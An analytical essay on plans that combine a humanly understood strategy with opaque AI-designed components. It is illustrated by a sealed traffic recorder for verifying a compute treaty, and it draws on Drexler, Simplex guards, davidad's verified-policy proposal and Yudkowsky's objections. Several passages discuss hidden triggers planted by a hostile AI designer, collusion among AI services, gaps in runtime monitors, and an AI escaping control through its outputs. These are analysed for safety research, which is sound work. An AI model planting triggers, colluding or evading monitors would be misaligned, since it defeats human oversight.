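# Plans with a humanly understood strategy and opaque, independently tested components

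## What the proposal is and what it assumes

Plans with an understood strategy and opaque components are meant to let people use the work of AI systems more capable than themselves while still deciding what to do for reasons they understand. The proposal covers high-leverage plans, which would change the world on a large scale, for instance by ending the period in which a single AI project could cause a catastrophe. People would check that the plan's overall argument is sound. They would not understand some of its components, such as monitoring hardware or a cryptographic protocol designed by an AI system, and would accept those on other evidence, such as independent tests. Writers on AI safety disagree about whether this would leave people in control.

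### The problem

Institutions usually check a plan by having a competent person read it. This works when the reader knows roughly as much as the author. It works less well when the author is an AI system that knows more than any available reader, because the system may have considered options the reader never thought of, and the plan will take effect in a world the system understands better than the reader does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, makes a stronger version of this point in a list of difficulties on the website of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He uses the term "pivotal act" for an action that prevents others from later destroying the world with AI. He holds that any pivotal act we cannot already perform will depend on facts that the AI has worked out and we have not, so we could not foresee all its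 results before carrying it out.

If that is right, overseers can reject the plan and lose what it offers, or they can carry it out on faith. The proposal is meant as a middle option. It doesn't require anyone to understand the whole plan, and aims to separate the parts people need to understand from those they could accept for other reasons.

### The proposal and its terms

A plan's strategy is its top-level argument that the plan will reach its goal if each component does its stated job. A component, as in ordinary engineering usage, is a part of the plan with a stated job and a stated boundary, such as a device, a program or a protocol. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes a system as a set of interacting components, each of which is itself a system, down to components whose internal structure nobody can make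 out or needs to. A component is opaque when the people relying on it do not understand its inner workings, so their analysis stops at its boundary whether or not they would like to look further.

Because people cannot see how an opaque component works, they rely on a specification, which states exactly what the component must and must not do, and on evidence that the component meets it. People therefore need to be able to read and judge the specification. Avižienis and colleagues point out that a system can meet its specification and still fail its users because the specification describes the wrong job. No amount of evidence that the component meets its specification would reveal this mistake.

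The idea owes most to the engineer Eric Drexler. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argued that people can understand and control a large AI system at the level of what its parts do, even if they cannot read the algorithms inside. They can decide what information each part receives and monitor what passes between the parts. *The Open Agency Model* (Drexler, 2023) applies similar thinking to plans. Some AI systems propose plans, others criticise them and others carry out bounded tasks, and the plans are written in a form that people may be able to read. Drexler had AI models in mind as the opaque parts. The proposal extends the idea to components that AI models design and that people would then build and install.

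Three kinds of evidence could support using an opaque component. Testing means running it on many inputs and comparing its behaviour with the specification. A proof shows mathematically that a design meets its specification in every case the proof covers. If a proof checker, a small program, confirms each step, people don't have to trust whoever or whatever wrote the proof. Redundant checks use several parts to do the same job, preferably in different ways, in the hope that they will not all fail together.

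### An example: two states and a sealed device

Suppose two rival states agree not to train any AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation. Each would gain by cheating while the other complied, so each wants to verify that the other is complying. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) explores how far the US and China could cooperate on such checks. In November 2026, the US announced that both countries' presidents wanted humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither government explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

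In the example, an AI system has designed a sealed device whose workings no engineer on either side can follow. One device sits at each data centre, on the cables that connect the chips to one another and to the outside world. It keeps fingerprints of all the data that pass through. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the data, and it changes if the data change. The site's operator reports which jobs the chips ran. Inspectors then pick fingerprints at random, ask for the data behind them, and check that the data match both the fingerprints and the operator's report.

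The strategy has four premises:

1. Sites: each state knows of every site with enough chips to break the limit.
2. Recording: at every such site the device records all the traffic.
3. Audits: random audits of the records expose false reports.
4. Response: exposure brings a response strong enough to stop the violation or to deter it.

A reader can follow the argument without knowing any electronics. A forbidden training run has to happen somewhere, and by the sites premise that place has a device. The run produces traffic, which the device records. The operator must then either admit to the run or file a false report, which an audit exposes, and the response then deals with the violation. The reader can also see that the argument needs every premise. If one data centre is undeclared, for example, perfect recording everywhere else would not reveal a run there.

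The device helps establish only the recording premise, and even then guards or cameras must make sure that no cable bypasses it. It does nothing for the sites premise, which may well be the weaker of the two. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare the tasks of keeping monitored sites compliant, tracking new chips and finding hidden chips. They conclude that finding hidden chips is the first task to become unworkable as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls. The response premise depends on politics and institutions.

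The audit premise rests partly on arithmetic. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and inspectors challenge *k* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), which describes a device of roughly this kind, gives the example of 3,200 challenges. If 0.1% of records are false, that many challenges give a 96% chance of catching at least one, however much traffic the site handles. The chance depends heavily on *p*. If a cheat needs to falsify only one record in a million, it falls to about 0.3%, and inspectors would need some 3.2 million challenges to get back to 96%. They also need a way to recognise a false record when they draw one. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*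 (2025) provides for rerunning declared jobs to confirm that the declarations are accurate.

The formula also assumes that the records are complete. If the device silently omits the traffic of a forbidden run, inspectors sample only the remaining records, every challenge passes, and the formula still gives 96%. An undetected failure of the device would therefore defeat the audits too.

*The Closing Window* (2026) describes two alternatives to the device for states that do not trust the monitoring of chips. They might insist on full visibility into each other's workloads, which would expose secrets. As a last resort, they might switch the chips off and let inspectors from the rival state confirm it, which would give up the chips' economic value. The device offers a way to keep both the secrets and the economic value.

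This makes the device part of the trusted base, meaning the parts that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold because nothing else checks them. The term comes from computer security, where NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry covers all the hardware and software that together enforce a system's security policy. In the example, the trusted base also includes the guards who watch the cables and the procedure that picks records at random. Here, "trusted" means only that the plan depends on these parts. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence, which leaves open whether accepting it was wise.

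### Why a component is opaque, and how it can fail

People may fail to understand a device for several reasons, and the reason affects how much the evidence about it is worth. *How the machine thinks*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell's study of systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguishes deliberate secrecy by companies or states, an onlooker's lack of technical training, and the opacity inherent in machine-learning algorithms. Lack of training matters less for two states that can hire any expert they like. Secrecy matters a good deal, because a manufacturer might withhold a design that competent engineers could understand, and an agreement to disclose it would then solve the problem. If the design is too complicated for anyone to understand, disclosure would not help, although patient study might.

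For this proposal, Burrell's list should also include a possibly hostile designer, who could arrange the device to mislead anyone who studies it. Drexler suggests training a second neural network to find out what information an unreadable one contains, but he allows for hostile design by restricting the method to representations that are "not adversarially opaque". An AI-designed device could be both complicated and hostile in design, and its owners might not be able to tell.

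Faults can also be accidental or deliberate. A deliberate fault is one that someone put there to do harm, and any other fault is accidental. Engineers sometimes also call honest bad decisions deliberate, such as skimping on memory to save money, but those count as accidental here. An accidental fault might make the device lose some data whenever traffic exceeds what its memory can hold. Tests under realistic load will probably show this, and how often it happens in the tests is some guide to how often it will happen in service. A deliberate fault might make the device stop recording for an hour after it receives one particular sequence of data, known only to the designer. That sequence is a hidden trigger, a rare input or condition on which a component departs from its specification. Hidden triggers can also arise by accident, but a planted one is worse for the tester because the designer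 can choose one that no test is likely to include.

A designer's innocent mistake and deliberate sabotage have different origins, but an adversary looking for weaknesses can exploit either. For example, an operator who discovers the memory problem can flood the cables on purpose during a forbidden run.

### Checking answers and relying on actions

It also matters whether people can check a component's output before acting on it. Suppose an AI system gives two numbers as the factors of a 600-digit number. A person with an ordinary computer can check every such answer by multiplying the two numbers, regardless of how the system found them or whether its designer was hostile. The system can therefore stay entirely opaque without entering the trusted base.

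The recording device is different because the states have to rely on it while the traffic flows. If it misses something, there may be no output to examine and no second copy of the traffic to compare. A drug, a power-grid controller or a missile interceptor would raise the same difficulty, in some cases with less chance to repair the damage.

Good design can sometimes move a component from one position towards the other. Cankaya and colleagues split the optical signal that carries the fingerprints to the inspectors, so the site's operator can recompute each fingerprint and confirm that nothing else was sent. They aim for a device with no processor that both sides must trust. How far this can go for components in general is one of the points in dispute.

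### Three views

On the first view, which is close to Drexler's, people stay in control because they set the goal, understand why the plan should reach it, and limit what each opaque part can do. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler goes further and argues that the way people organise the work can produce trustworthy results without a guarantee that every component is reliable. This depends heavily on whether the checks are independent. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six "largely independent" layers of verification, from security features inside chips to programmes for whistleblowers, but add that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. A shared supplier, design tool or blind spot could cause several layers to fail together.

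A second view, in the spirit of Yudkowsky's list, is that the arrangement only shifts the need for trust to the components. People understand the sentence "the device records all traffic", but whether it is true depends on a component they don't understand, which may have been designed by the planner they were worried about. The disagreement here is about what tests and proofs can establish about a component whose designer may be hostile, and whether people can judge the specification they are testing it against.

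On the third view, a plan's safety cannot be inferred from its parts. A reader who commented on *The Open Agency Model* observed that a system can drift somewhere nobody wants even if every component is sound, and gave the example of a badly behaved corporation staffed by good people. The monitoring plan could fail in the same way if, for instance, perfectly accurate devices led one state to move its training to smaller sites below the threshold that have no devices. Better evidence about the device would not settle whether guarantees about parts ever add up to a guarantee about the plan, or whether people can tell that a strategy with four premises has left out a fifth.

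## The case that opaque parts are compatible with control of the whole

People who defend this view argue that we can decide what goes into an opaque part, what its output may affect and what happens when it misbehaves, and that this can be enough for control, without claiming to know what happens inside the part. Their proposals differ mainly in where they put the control. Some put it at the part's boundary or in the organisation around it. Others rely on a simpler device that can override the part, or on a formal specification that its output must satisfy.

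### Control at the boundary

Drexler argues that developers know a good deal about what even an unreadable neural network can do, because they choose its training data, its training objective and what it receives in use. Information missing from all of a system's inputs will also be missing from its outputs, except for what a capable system can infer, and inference has limits. Drexler's example is that nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language. Skills are limited too, so a translation system will not turn out to be good at driving.

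The same reasoning applies to systems with many parts, because a component cannot pass on information it does not have, however it encodes its messages. Suppose one component has access to a state's military secrets and may send another component a single number between 0 and 255 at noon each day. That is one byte a day, so in a year the second component can receive at most 365 bytes from the first, about a short paragraph of text. We can calculate this limit without decoding the messages. The sending time is fixed because it could otherwise carry information too.

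Developers can also limit a system's resources and discard whatever it stored during a task once the task is finished. Drexler adds that pressure to keep models small and efficient tends to remove activities that don't serve the task. A system under such pressure might still do things nobody knows about, but he thinks these would not use many resources unless they served its external objectives. Developers can also monitor which services a system uses. If a system that organises food production starts to use services for synthesising neurotoxins, people can stop it without following its reasoning.

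These controls work best for limiting what a component can reveal or reach. In the monitoring example, each state fears that the device will leak secrets from its data centres. The design by Cankaya and colleagues addresses this with boundary control, letting the site's operator confirm everything that leaves. Boundary control does much less to ensure that the device records faithfully. The device has to receive the traffic to record it, so nobody can withhold the input that might contain a hidden trigger. The argument about computing resources doesn't help much here either, since comparing the traffic with one short stored pattern takes almost no computation.

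People know what went into a component they trained, but one that an AI system designs could contain anything that system knew, so the limits on it have to start with the designer's own inputs. Drexler describes his measures as options to draw on as experience accumulates, and does not claim that any of them would be sufficient.

### Structure in place of reliable parts

In Drexler's open agency model, separate AI systems propose, criticise and carry out plans, and people keep control through the way they organise the work. In Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), people choose the plan, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems. The agents that carry it out work in small steps, each with a budget and a schedule, while other systems monitor progress and report to people, who can revise the plan. Any of these systems could be far more capable than a person. Drexler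 compares the arrangement to a human organisation, and *Framework for a Hypercapable World* points out that human-built spacecraft reach the Moon although no single person understands everything about them.

The essay's boldest claim is that in such a structure "no component is critical". If so, people would not be limited to AI systems that are weak or that they have reason to trust. They could use safety tools as capable as the systems those tools are meant to secure. Drexler reasons that a deceptive proposal has to get past several critics, any one of which might expose it. This safeguard fails if the critics collude, but he thinks designers can prevent collusion.

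Whether a component is critical depends on the plan. In the monitoring plan, the recording device is critical if nothing else on the cable keeps a record. A second device from a different designer would make the first less critical, but the states would then depend on whatever compares the two. The people who choose between plans are also hard to replace. If two AI advisers disagree about a design that no engineer can follow, someone still has to decide which is right. The case for the open agency model is therefore strongest for proposals that people can compare before acting on them, and weaker for a device they must rely on while it runs.

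### Guards

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, computer scientists who work on critical systems such as aircraft controls, argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that strong confidence in a critical component requires a thorough understanding of how it works, and that nobody has this for machine learning. Testing alone cannot provide that confidence when failures must be extremely rare. They therefore want engineers to assume that the AI component may fail and to seek assurance elsewhere in the system. They contrast this "dependability" view with a "trustworthiness" view, in which engineers try to make the AI component itself good enough through careful training and examination. They expect real systems to need some of both.

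Engineers' main tool for controlling an opaque AI is the guard, a separate component that checks the AI's behaviour during operation and intervenes when necessary. For example, an AI system might fly an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system tracks the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if it strays. Engineers can vouch for both conventional systems, so they can vouch for the limit on the aircraft's position without knowing how the AI flies. Sometimes they can change the job to make a guard possible. A driverless shuttle bus on an isolated track, for example, doesn't need AI to recognise pedestrians.

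A guard also needs reliable information about its surroundings. If the guard in a self-driving car relies on the perception of the AI system it is guarding, it will miss any pedestrian that system misses. A guard with simple sensors of its own avoids this problem, but may be able to do little more than brake hard. Bloomfield and Rushby propose using layers, as nuclear power stations do. One system runs the plant, another keeps it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down if the second fails to do so. The safety guarantee depends on the shutdown system, while the other layers make shutdowns rare enough to tolerate. Bloomfield and Rushby would use diverse AI systems that check one another to reduce shutdowns, but would not base the safety guarantee on that diversity.

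Some components need no guard because people can check each output before using it, as with the factors of a large number. Some automated reasoning programs also produce a certificate that a separate program can check, though a valid certificate does not show that the reasoning's premises are true.

A guard for the recording device would need independent access to the traffic. Engineers could put a plain packet counter on each cable and compare its count with the number of fingerprints in the record. Both states could understand the counter, and it would expose a device that stopped recording for an hour, but not one that recorded the right number of fingerprints while computing some of them from harmless data. To catch that, the guard would have to do most of what the recorder does, and the states might then prefer to use the guard alone.

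### The Simplex architecture

Engineers originally developed the Simplex architecture to try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical machines. It has three parts: a complex controller that performs well but nobody can vouch for, a simple controller that engineers understand, and a safety monitor that switches between them. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues built two such systems with neural networks as the complex controllers (*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025).

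In one of them, a motor turns a horizontal arm and a rod swings freely at the arm's end. The controller has to keep the rod balanced upright. Four numbers describe the state *x* of the system at any moment: the angles of the arm and the rod, and how fast each is changing. The simple controller uses a textbook method, setting the motor's voltage from the state's distance to the balanced position. The architecture then works as follows:

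1. Before operation, the engineers estimate the set of states from which the simple controller can bring the rod back to balance. They cannot calculate this set exactly, so they look for an ellipsoid that fits inside it. The ellipsoid contains every state for which *x*ᵀ*Px* < 1, where *P* is a fixed matrix.
2. During operation, the monitor runs every two milliseconds and checks the value of *x*ᵀ*Px*. Zero means perfect balance, and one is the edge of the ellipsoid.
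3. As long as the value stays below 1, the network may control the motor, because the simple controller could still rescue the rod.
4. If the state leaves the ellipsoid, the monitor disconnects the network and the simple controller takes over. The monitor also checks that the network's commands arrive on time. In 10,000 measurements the slowest took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available.
5. The network gets control back once the value has fallen below 0.1. The gap between 0.1 and 1 prevents rapid switching back and forth.

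The safety argument does not depend on how the network works, so it would be the same if the network had a trillion parameters instead of 769. It does require isolation, so the network ran in a separate part of the computer with no direct access to the motor, and its commands had to pass through the trusted side. When Nesti and colleagues pushed the rod hard, the network drove it towards a fall, and the monitor switched to the simple controller, which restored the balance.

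Nesti and colleagues also describe a gap in the guarantee. The monitor checks the present state, so a single bad command could move the rod from inside the ellipsoid to a state from which it can't be recovered before the next check. To prevent this, the monitor has to predict the next state and switch if the prediction falls outside the ellipsoid. They left the prediction out because computing time was short, their ellipsoid was cautious, and the problem never came up in extensive experiments. That is reasonable for a network that errs by accident. The experiments are less reassuring about a hostile controller, because its designer could have it issue the worst command when the rod is at the edge.

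The ellipsoid depends on a model of the machine. The engineers varied the model's numbers by 5% and sampled states along the ellipsoid's edge. The simple controller recovered from every state they sampled, though they acknowledge that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

In their other system, a neural network drove a small rover down a corridor. The monitor used only laser distance measurements and imposed lower speed limits as obstacles got closer, ending in a full stop. When the experimenters threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. They then doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attack, and the rover still reached the end of the corridor.

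The protection was better in front than at the sides. Nesti and colleagues tested the front zones at close to the rover's top speed of about 3 metres per second. They kept the side zones small because larger ones would have caused too many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide, and they justified this partly by the network's normal limit of 1 metre per second. The guard therefore relied on the speed limit of the network it was meant to guard against, and the imitation attack removed that limit. The successful run is encouraging but doesn't show that the side zones are large enough at the higher speed.

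### Actions with no fallback

A Simplex design needs a safe state, such as a stopped train or a shut-down reactor, and a simple way to reach it. High-leverage plans may have nothing comparable. In the monitoring plan, the states could switch off the chips at a suspicious site, which is simple and easy to confirm, but this works only during the forbidden training run. Once the run is over and someone has copied the finished model elsewhere, switching off the chips cannot restore a safe state. Launching an interceptor at a supposed missile, or releasing an engineered organism into the wild, may rule out a return to safety from the first action.

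Bloomfield and Rushby accept this limit. They write that resilience, meaning recovery after a failure, does not directly apply to existential or irreversible risks, although the same techniques could give early warning and detect near misses. People can also divide a plan into stages and keep a fallback for each, much as Drexler's agents work in small steps. But when they reach a stage they can neither divide nor undo, they have to judge the action beforehand, from a prediction of its effects.

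### Search inside a formal specification

David Dalrymple (davidad) proposed a way to make that judgement formal in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). He aimed to end the period of acute risk from AI without creating worse risks. The design separates three tasks: describing the world and what people want, planning, and acting. People would first build, with help from AI systems, a mathematical model of the relevant parts of the world that they understood as well as scientists understand existing science. They would also write a formal specification of the outcomes to avoid. A highly capable AI system would then search for a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation.

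The search can be completely opaque, because people would use its result only if a verified checking program established that the policy satisfies the specification in the model. Other AI systems may suggest shortcuts to the checker, but these can affect only how long the check takes, not whether its verdict is correct.

Since nobody knows the world exactly, davidad uses a whole set of models and requires the policy to do well in all of them. In simplified form, with a tolerated risk *ε*, a policy *π* passes if

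P_M(specification holds | *π*) ≥ 1 − *ε* for every model *M* in the set.

Suppose the tolerated risk is 0.1% and the policy is a version of the monitoring plan. In two models, the specification holds with probability 99.99%. In a third, which allows for states moving their training to small sites without devices, the probability is only 60%. The policy fails because of the third model, regardless of the results in the other two. If the people who built the set of models had never thought of small sites, the same policy would have passed. As a commenter who summarised the proposal noted, a harmful policy fails the test if some model in the set represents the harm.

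The models and the specification both have to cover the harms that matter. Davidad presented the project's assumptions as plausible hypotheses, and argued that if one were false, people would find out before deployment, so the project would fail without causing a catastrophe. This is convincing for the hypothesis that checking is feasible, because nobody would deploy a policy if the checker couldn't verify any. The argument is less convincing for the hypotheses about the model and the specification, because a proof can be valid even if the model omits an important mechanism, and the proof wouldn't reveal the omission. Searching hard for a policy that passes makes this problem worse, since the search may find one that passes only because of a gap in the model or specification.

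*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a broader family of such designs, each with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model should cover all future effects that bear on the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. It doesn't have to be complete, which makes the task much smaller, but people still have to know which effects are relevant. Bloomfield and Rushby regard proposals of this kind as speculative.

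In 2024 ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, launched a programme under Dalrymple to develop the idea. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a particular application, such as balancing an electricity grid. The programme later dropped its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team. ARIA (2025) explained that it expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon without one, because frontier AI had progressed so fast.

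The search has thus become easier to obtain than davidad's plan assumed, but Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), judges timely international consensus on a gatekeeper less likely than before. The programme has moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for mathematical modelling and verification, including tools that help people examine specifications. Ammann expects that as AI systems take over more of the search for proofs, the trusted base will increasingly consist of the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to understand and audit themselves.

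## The case that opaque parts only move the trust elsewhere

People who rely on a component's specification instead of understanding the component have to know what the specification should contain. Sceptics doubt that people can know this when the component uses knowledge that only its designer has. They argue that approving a plan with such a component means trusting the designer, much as accepting the whole plan unread would.

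### The argument in steps

The argument comes mostly from Yudkowsky's list of difficulties on MIRI's website. He doesn't discuss plans that combine an understood strategy with opaque components, so the version below adds the premise about location to apply his points to such plans.

1. New knowledge: a plan that people could not already carry out draws on knowledge they lack.
2. Location: if people understand the strategy, the missing knowledge sits in the components.
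3. Foresight: people can specify and test only the effects they can foresee.
4. Conclusion: a component may have harmful effects that no specification mentions and no test looks for, so people who approve the plan are trusting whoever designed the components.

Yudkowsky argues that people cannot foresee all the effects of an AI's actions because the AI searches through more options than they do and their knowledge of the world is incomplete. He adds that they could do so only if the AI were much weaker than they are in that domain, and that they could not do so even for a hostile human as clever as themselves. He concludes that people could not check any pivotal act and then safely carry it out.

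### The air conditioner

Yudkowsky illustrates the point with an air conditioner. A thirteenth-century builder shown the complete drawings could follow every pipe and still not know why the air comes out cold. A fluid with a low boiling point boils in a coil inside the room and takes heat from the air. A compressor then squeezes the vapour until it is hotter than the air outdoors, so it gives off its heat in an outdoor coil and turns back into liquid. A valve lowers the pressure and the cycle starts again. The builder doesn't know that the boiling point depends on pressure or that compressing a gas heats it, and neither fact is in the drawings.

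Yudkowsky uses the example to argue that a superintelligence could defeat its human operators by methods they would not understand even if they saw them. He points out that human minds are poorly understood and subject to oddities such as optical illusions and hypnosis. If components can also work by methods people would not understand, people could have the full design of a device and still not know what it will do.

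The builder could, however, switch the machine on and feel the cold air. People can test an opaque component for an effect they already want, but it is harder to test for effects they don't know to look for. In the 1930s, engineers who understood refrigeration well adopted chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants because the chemicals were neither poisonous nor flammable. The tests for poison and fire were sound, but nobody had thought to check for effects on the upper atmosphere, and chemists worked out only in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone.

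This case supports the foresight premise, but it also weakens the contrast between opaque and ordinary components, because the engineers understood their refrigerators and still missed the harm. An AI designer might also know about a harmful effect when nobody else does, and choose the design because of it.

### Soares's dilemma and the shell game

The comments under davidad's 2022 proposal include a short dispute about whether dividing up the work avoids the problem. It starts from an objection Nate Soares of MIRI had made to Drexler. Soares expected that if developers split an AI system into separate services, either the services would lack whatever makes general intelligence powerful and be too weak to matter, or one of them would contain enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem. According to Soares, one hard part of that problem is a "sharp left turn", when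 a system's abilities start to generalise widely but its alignment does not, and safety properties that held before are likely to break. A service that went through such a change might no longer fit the specification people had written for it.

The reply, evidently davidad's own, places the powerful AI in the planning stage, where formal specifications and a checking program keep it directed at the right objective. He accepts that this avoids the central problem if that problem is to build a system humanity could happily defer to forever. He offers the design as a compromise for when time is short and the theory is not ready.

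Another commenter, who admitted to having at most skimmed the post, thought this set the bar too high. The commenter saw the central problem as building a system that gains understanding people lack and uses it for an impressive real-world task without killing them. The commenter also worried that proposals like davidad's risk "playing shell games with the generator of large effects on the world", though no more than similar proposals do.

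*Shell games* (tsvibt, 2022), by an alignment researcher, explains this worry with the example of a perpetual motion machine. The inventor of a wheel with shifting weights can give a plausible account of each part, and whenever someone asks where the energy comes from, the inventor points to a different part. Someone who proposes an AI safety scheme can likewise claim that each component is too weak to affect the world much while the whole can transform it. This claim isn't absurd, since a brain consists of neurons that can do very little individually. But at some point the system has to work out how to produce the large effects, and people can't know what the system is aimed at unless they understand how that happens. Knowing that each part is weak isn't enough to conclude that the whole is safe.

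davidad gave a definite answer to the question of where this happens. Building the model of the world would mostly consolidate science that people already understand. The planning stage would supply the superhuman ingenuity, in the form of engineering, and he regards engineering as the main source of large effects. His answer also bears on the air conditioner. The medieval builder was missing laws of nature, but davidad suspects that existing data are not enough to settle most open questions in physics, so even a very capable AI could not deduce the answers and exploit them. If he is right, people could check its designs against a model built from known science. This is more convincing for electronics than for living things. Chemists know the laws that govern a new molecule, but nobody can calculate from those laws what the molecule will do in a forest's soil.

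A further reply, most likely by Drexler, rejects the first half of Soares's dilemma. He thinks the services can be superintelligent because people can easily arrange conditions that make collusion among them fragile. This explains how the services could be strong enough to matter. It also deals with the alignment problem inside a strong service only if the other services expose that service's bad work, and Yudkowsky expects sufficiently capable AIs to cooperate with one another instead.

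### A released machine and a sealed recorder

How strong the argument is depends on the component's job. A job is bounded if people can write down the set *X* of possible inputs and a function *f* that gives the correct output for each of them. The specification for a device *D* is then

*D*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x* in *X*, with no other effect outside the device's boundary.

A job is open-ended if nobody can write such a list, because the component acts on surroundings that people cannot describe in full.

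In Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act, self-replicating molecular machines spread through the air and melt every GPU, the type of chip used to train AI models. He does not recommend this, and he thinks it would be needlessly hard to align because the machines would have to work in a very complicated environment. Suppose that an AI system designed such a machine anyway. The strategy is easy to understand because a rival project would struggle to train a dangerous model without GPUs. But the specification would be open-ended. It would require the machine to melt GPUs and harm nothing else, and nobody could list everything else in the world. Testers could expose mice, wheat and aluminium to the machine in a sealed chamber, but they could not test every species of soil bacterium or find out how the machine behaves after years of copying itself outdoors. The argument therefore applies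 in full, and the overseers depend on the designer almost as much as if they had never read the strategy.

The recording device in the monitoring plan has a bounded job, which is to compute *f*, a fingerprint function that the two states chose themselves. An engineer with an ordinary computer can work out the correct fingerprint for any sample of data, though perhaps not at the speed of the traffic. The engineers don't know how to build the device, but they know what it should do and could recognise any single mistake. The premise about new knowledge is still true of this plan, but it counts less against the plan because people can know which of a device's effects matter without knowing how to make it.

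The monitoring plan also has a good answer to tsvibt's question about where the large effects come from. They come from two governments that agree to a limit and respond to violations, rather than from a machine as in the molecular machine plan, and people understand reasonably well how governments do that.

The two states must still place some trust in the designer, because they need the device to be right for every input, including any hidden trigger the designer may have planted, and to send nothing out unnoticed. But these are definite questions on which people can gather evidence. The device's bounded job does not limit the harm from a failure, since a forbidden training run that it misses could produce a model with effects as open-ended as those of the molecular machine.

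Many components fall between these two cases, and a modest job description can be misleading. A component that writes advice for heads of government only produces text, but the text acts on human minds, which is the domain Yudkowsky's air conditioner example was meant to address. He concedes that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a person at something very simple, such as tic-tac-toe. Returning a number for inspectors to compare with another number is much closer to tic-tac-toe than advising a head of government is.

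Testing the device doesn't reduce the danger from the AI that designed it, because that AI has to run before there is anything to test. In the MIRI list, Yudkowsky argues that an AI much smarter than humans could probably escape their control just by producing outputs for them to look at. A system that can design a secure recorder probably also knows a good deal about breaking into computers. People could reduce the risk by asking only for a circuit in a fixed format, with no explanation that might persuade anyone, but they would still have to keep the AI confined while it worked.

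### Whether a bounded component can change much

Yudkowsky has himself shown interest in an even more bounded case. In a written conversation in September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him whether an AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky answered that if some pivotal act needed only an AI that proved theorems, without having to explain them to people, building one would immediately become the obvious line of research, although he would not know how to build even that AI safely. He knew of no theorem that would save the world by itself, so he imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of one difficult conjecture. In that case he saw a plausible though uncertain route to survival.

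A sceptic could similarly say of the recorder that if people know the correct output for every input, perhaps they could build the device themselves, and then the plan gains nothing from superhuman design. Yudkowsky told Ngo that if a sufficient act did not require superintelligence, people could carry it out now, and that he could find no such act. One reason, from the MIRI list, is that people who want to stop dangerous projects face opponents of roughly their own ability, so to win they would need a system that can do things they could not have worked out themselves.

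But people may know what a device should do and still be unable to build one that is cheap, fast and secure enough to use. Suppose the best equipment they can build would fingerprint only a tenth of a data centre's traffic. An operator could hide a forbidden run in the rest. An AI-designed device ten times as fast would fingerprint all of the traffic without changing the strategy.

Arms control offers a precedent. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union allow each other to photograph their territory from the air, and the Soviet government refused. By 1972 satellites could photograph missile silos without permission, and the two countries signed the SALT I agreements, which relied on such methods for verification. This supports the claim that better components can make an old idea practical, in this case counting missiles from above. But both sides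 had engineers who understood satellites, so it isn't evidence that people can safely rely on opaque components.

Better components help only if the plan lacks good ones. If the states do not intend to respond to violations, a perfect recorder will not change that. This is the strongest part of the sceptic's reply, because most of the obstacles to a high-leverage plan may come from the people who oppose it.

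Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI models from human feedback, rejects the assumption that one act has to do everything. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to the list, he argues that aligned AI systems can reduce the danger in many ways, such as by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risks convincingly, and taking up resources that a hostile AI might otherwise have used to grow. He also thinks governments are more likely to restrict powerful computers through ordinary politics than Yudkowsky's overall odds of survival suggest, although he agrees this would be an unusual success. If Christiano is right, the recorder would be useful even if it only made an agreement easier to reach between governments that already had some interest in one.

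### Whether checking is easier than designing

Christiano also disputes the foresight premise. He thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong that people could not verify an AI's proposals, and clearly overconfident about it. He argues that checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every domain of research and development. For example, he says that recognising a good computer science paper is easier than writing one, and that finding out whether someone has built a good GPU is much easier than building it.

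John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks the intuition that solutions are easier to check than to find comes from an unrepresentative set of problems. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he traces it to NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. For example, a computer can quickly check a password that would take a very long time to guess. Nearly all computer scientists believe that some problems in NP can't be solved quickly. But NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so we can infer little from it about problems in general.

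Wentworth's counterexample is choosing a refrigerator. He wants to know which model is best by his own long-term values, but he could not write down a test for this. If an AI gave him a proof that one model was best, he would not know whether the proof's assumptions about his values were correct. One commenter objected that this is not a hard problem in the computer scientist's sense, because nobody has stated it precisely enough to make it a computational problem. That seems right, and it matches the difference between the two components. The two states can specify exactly what the recorder must do, but nobody can fully specify what the molecular machine must not do.

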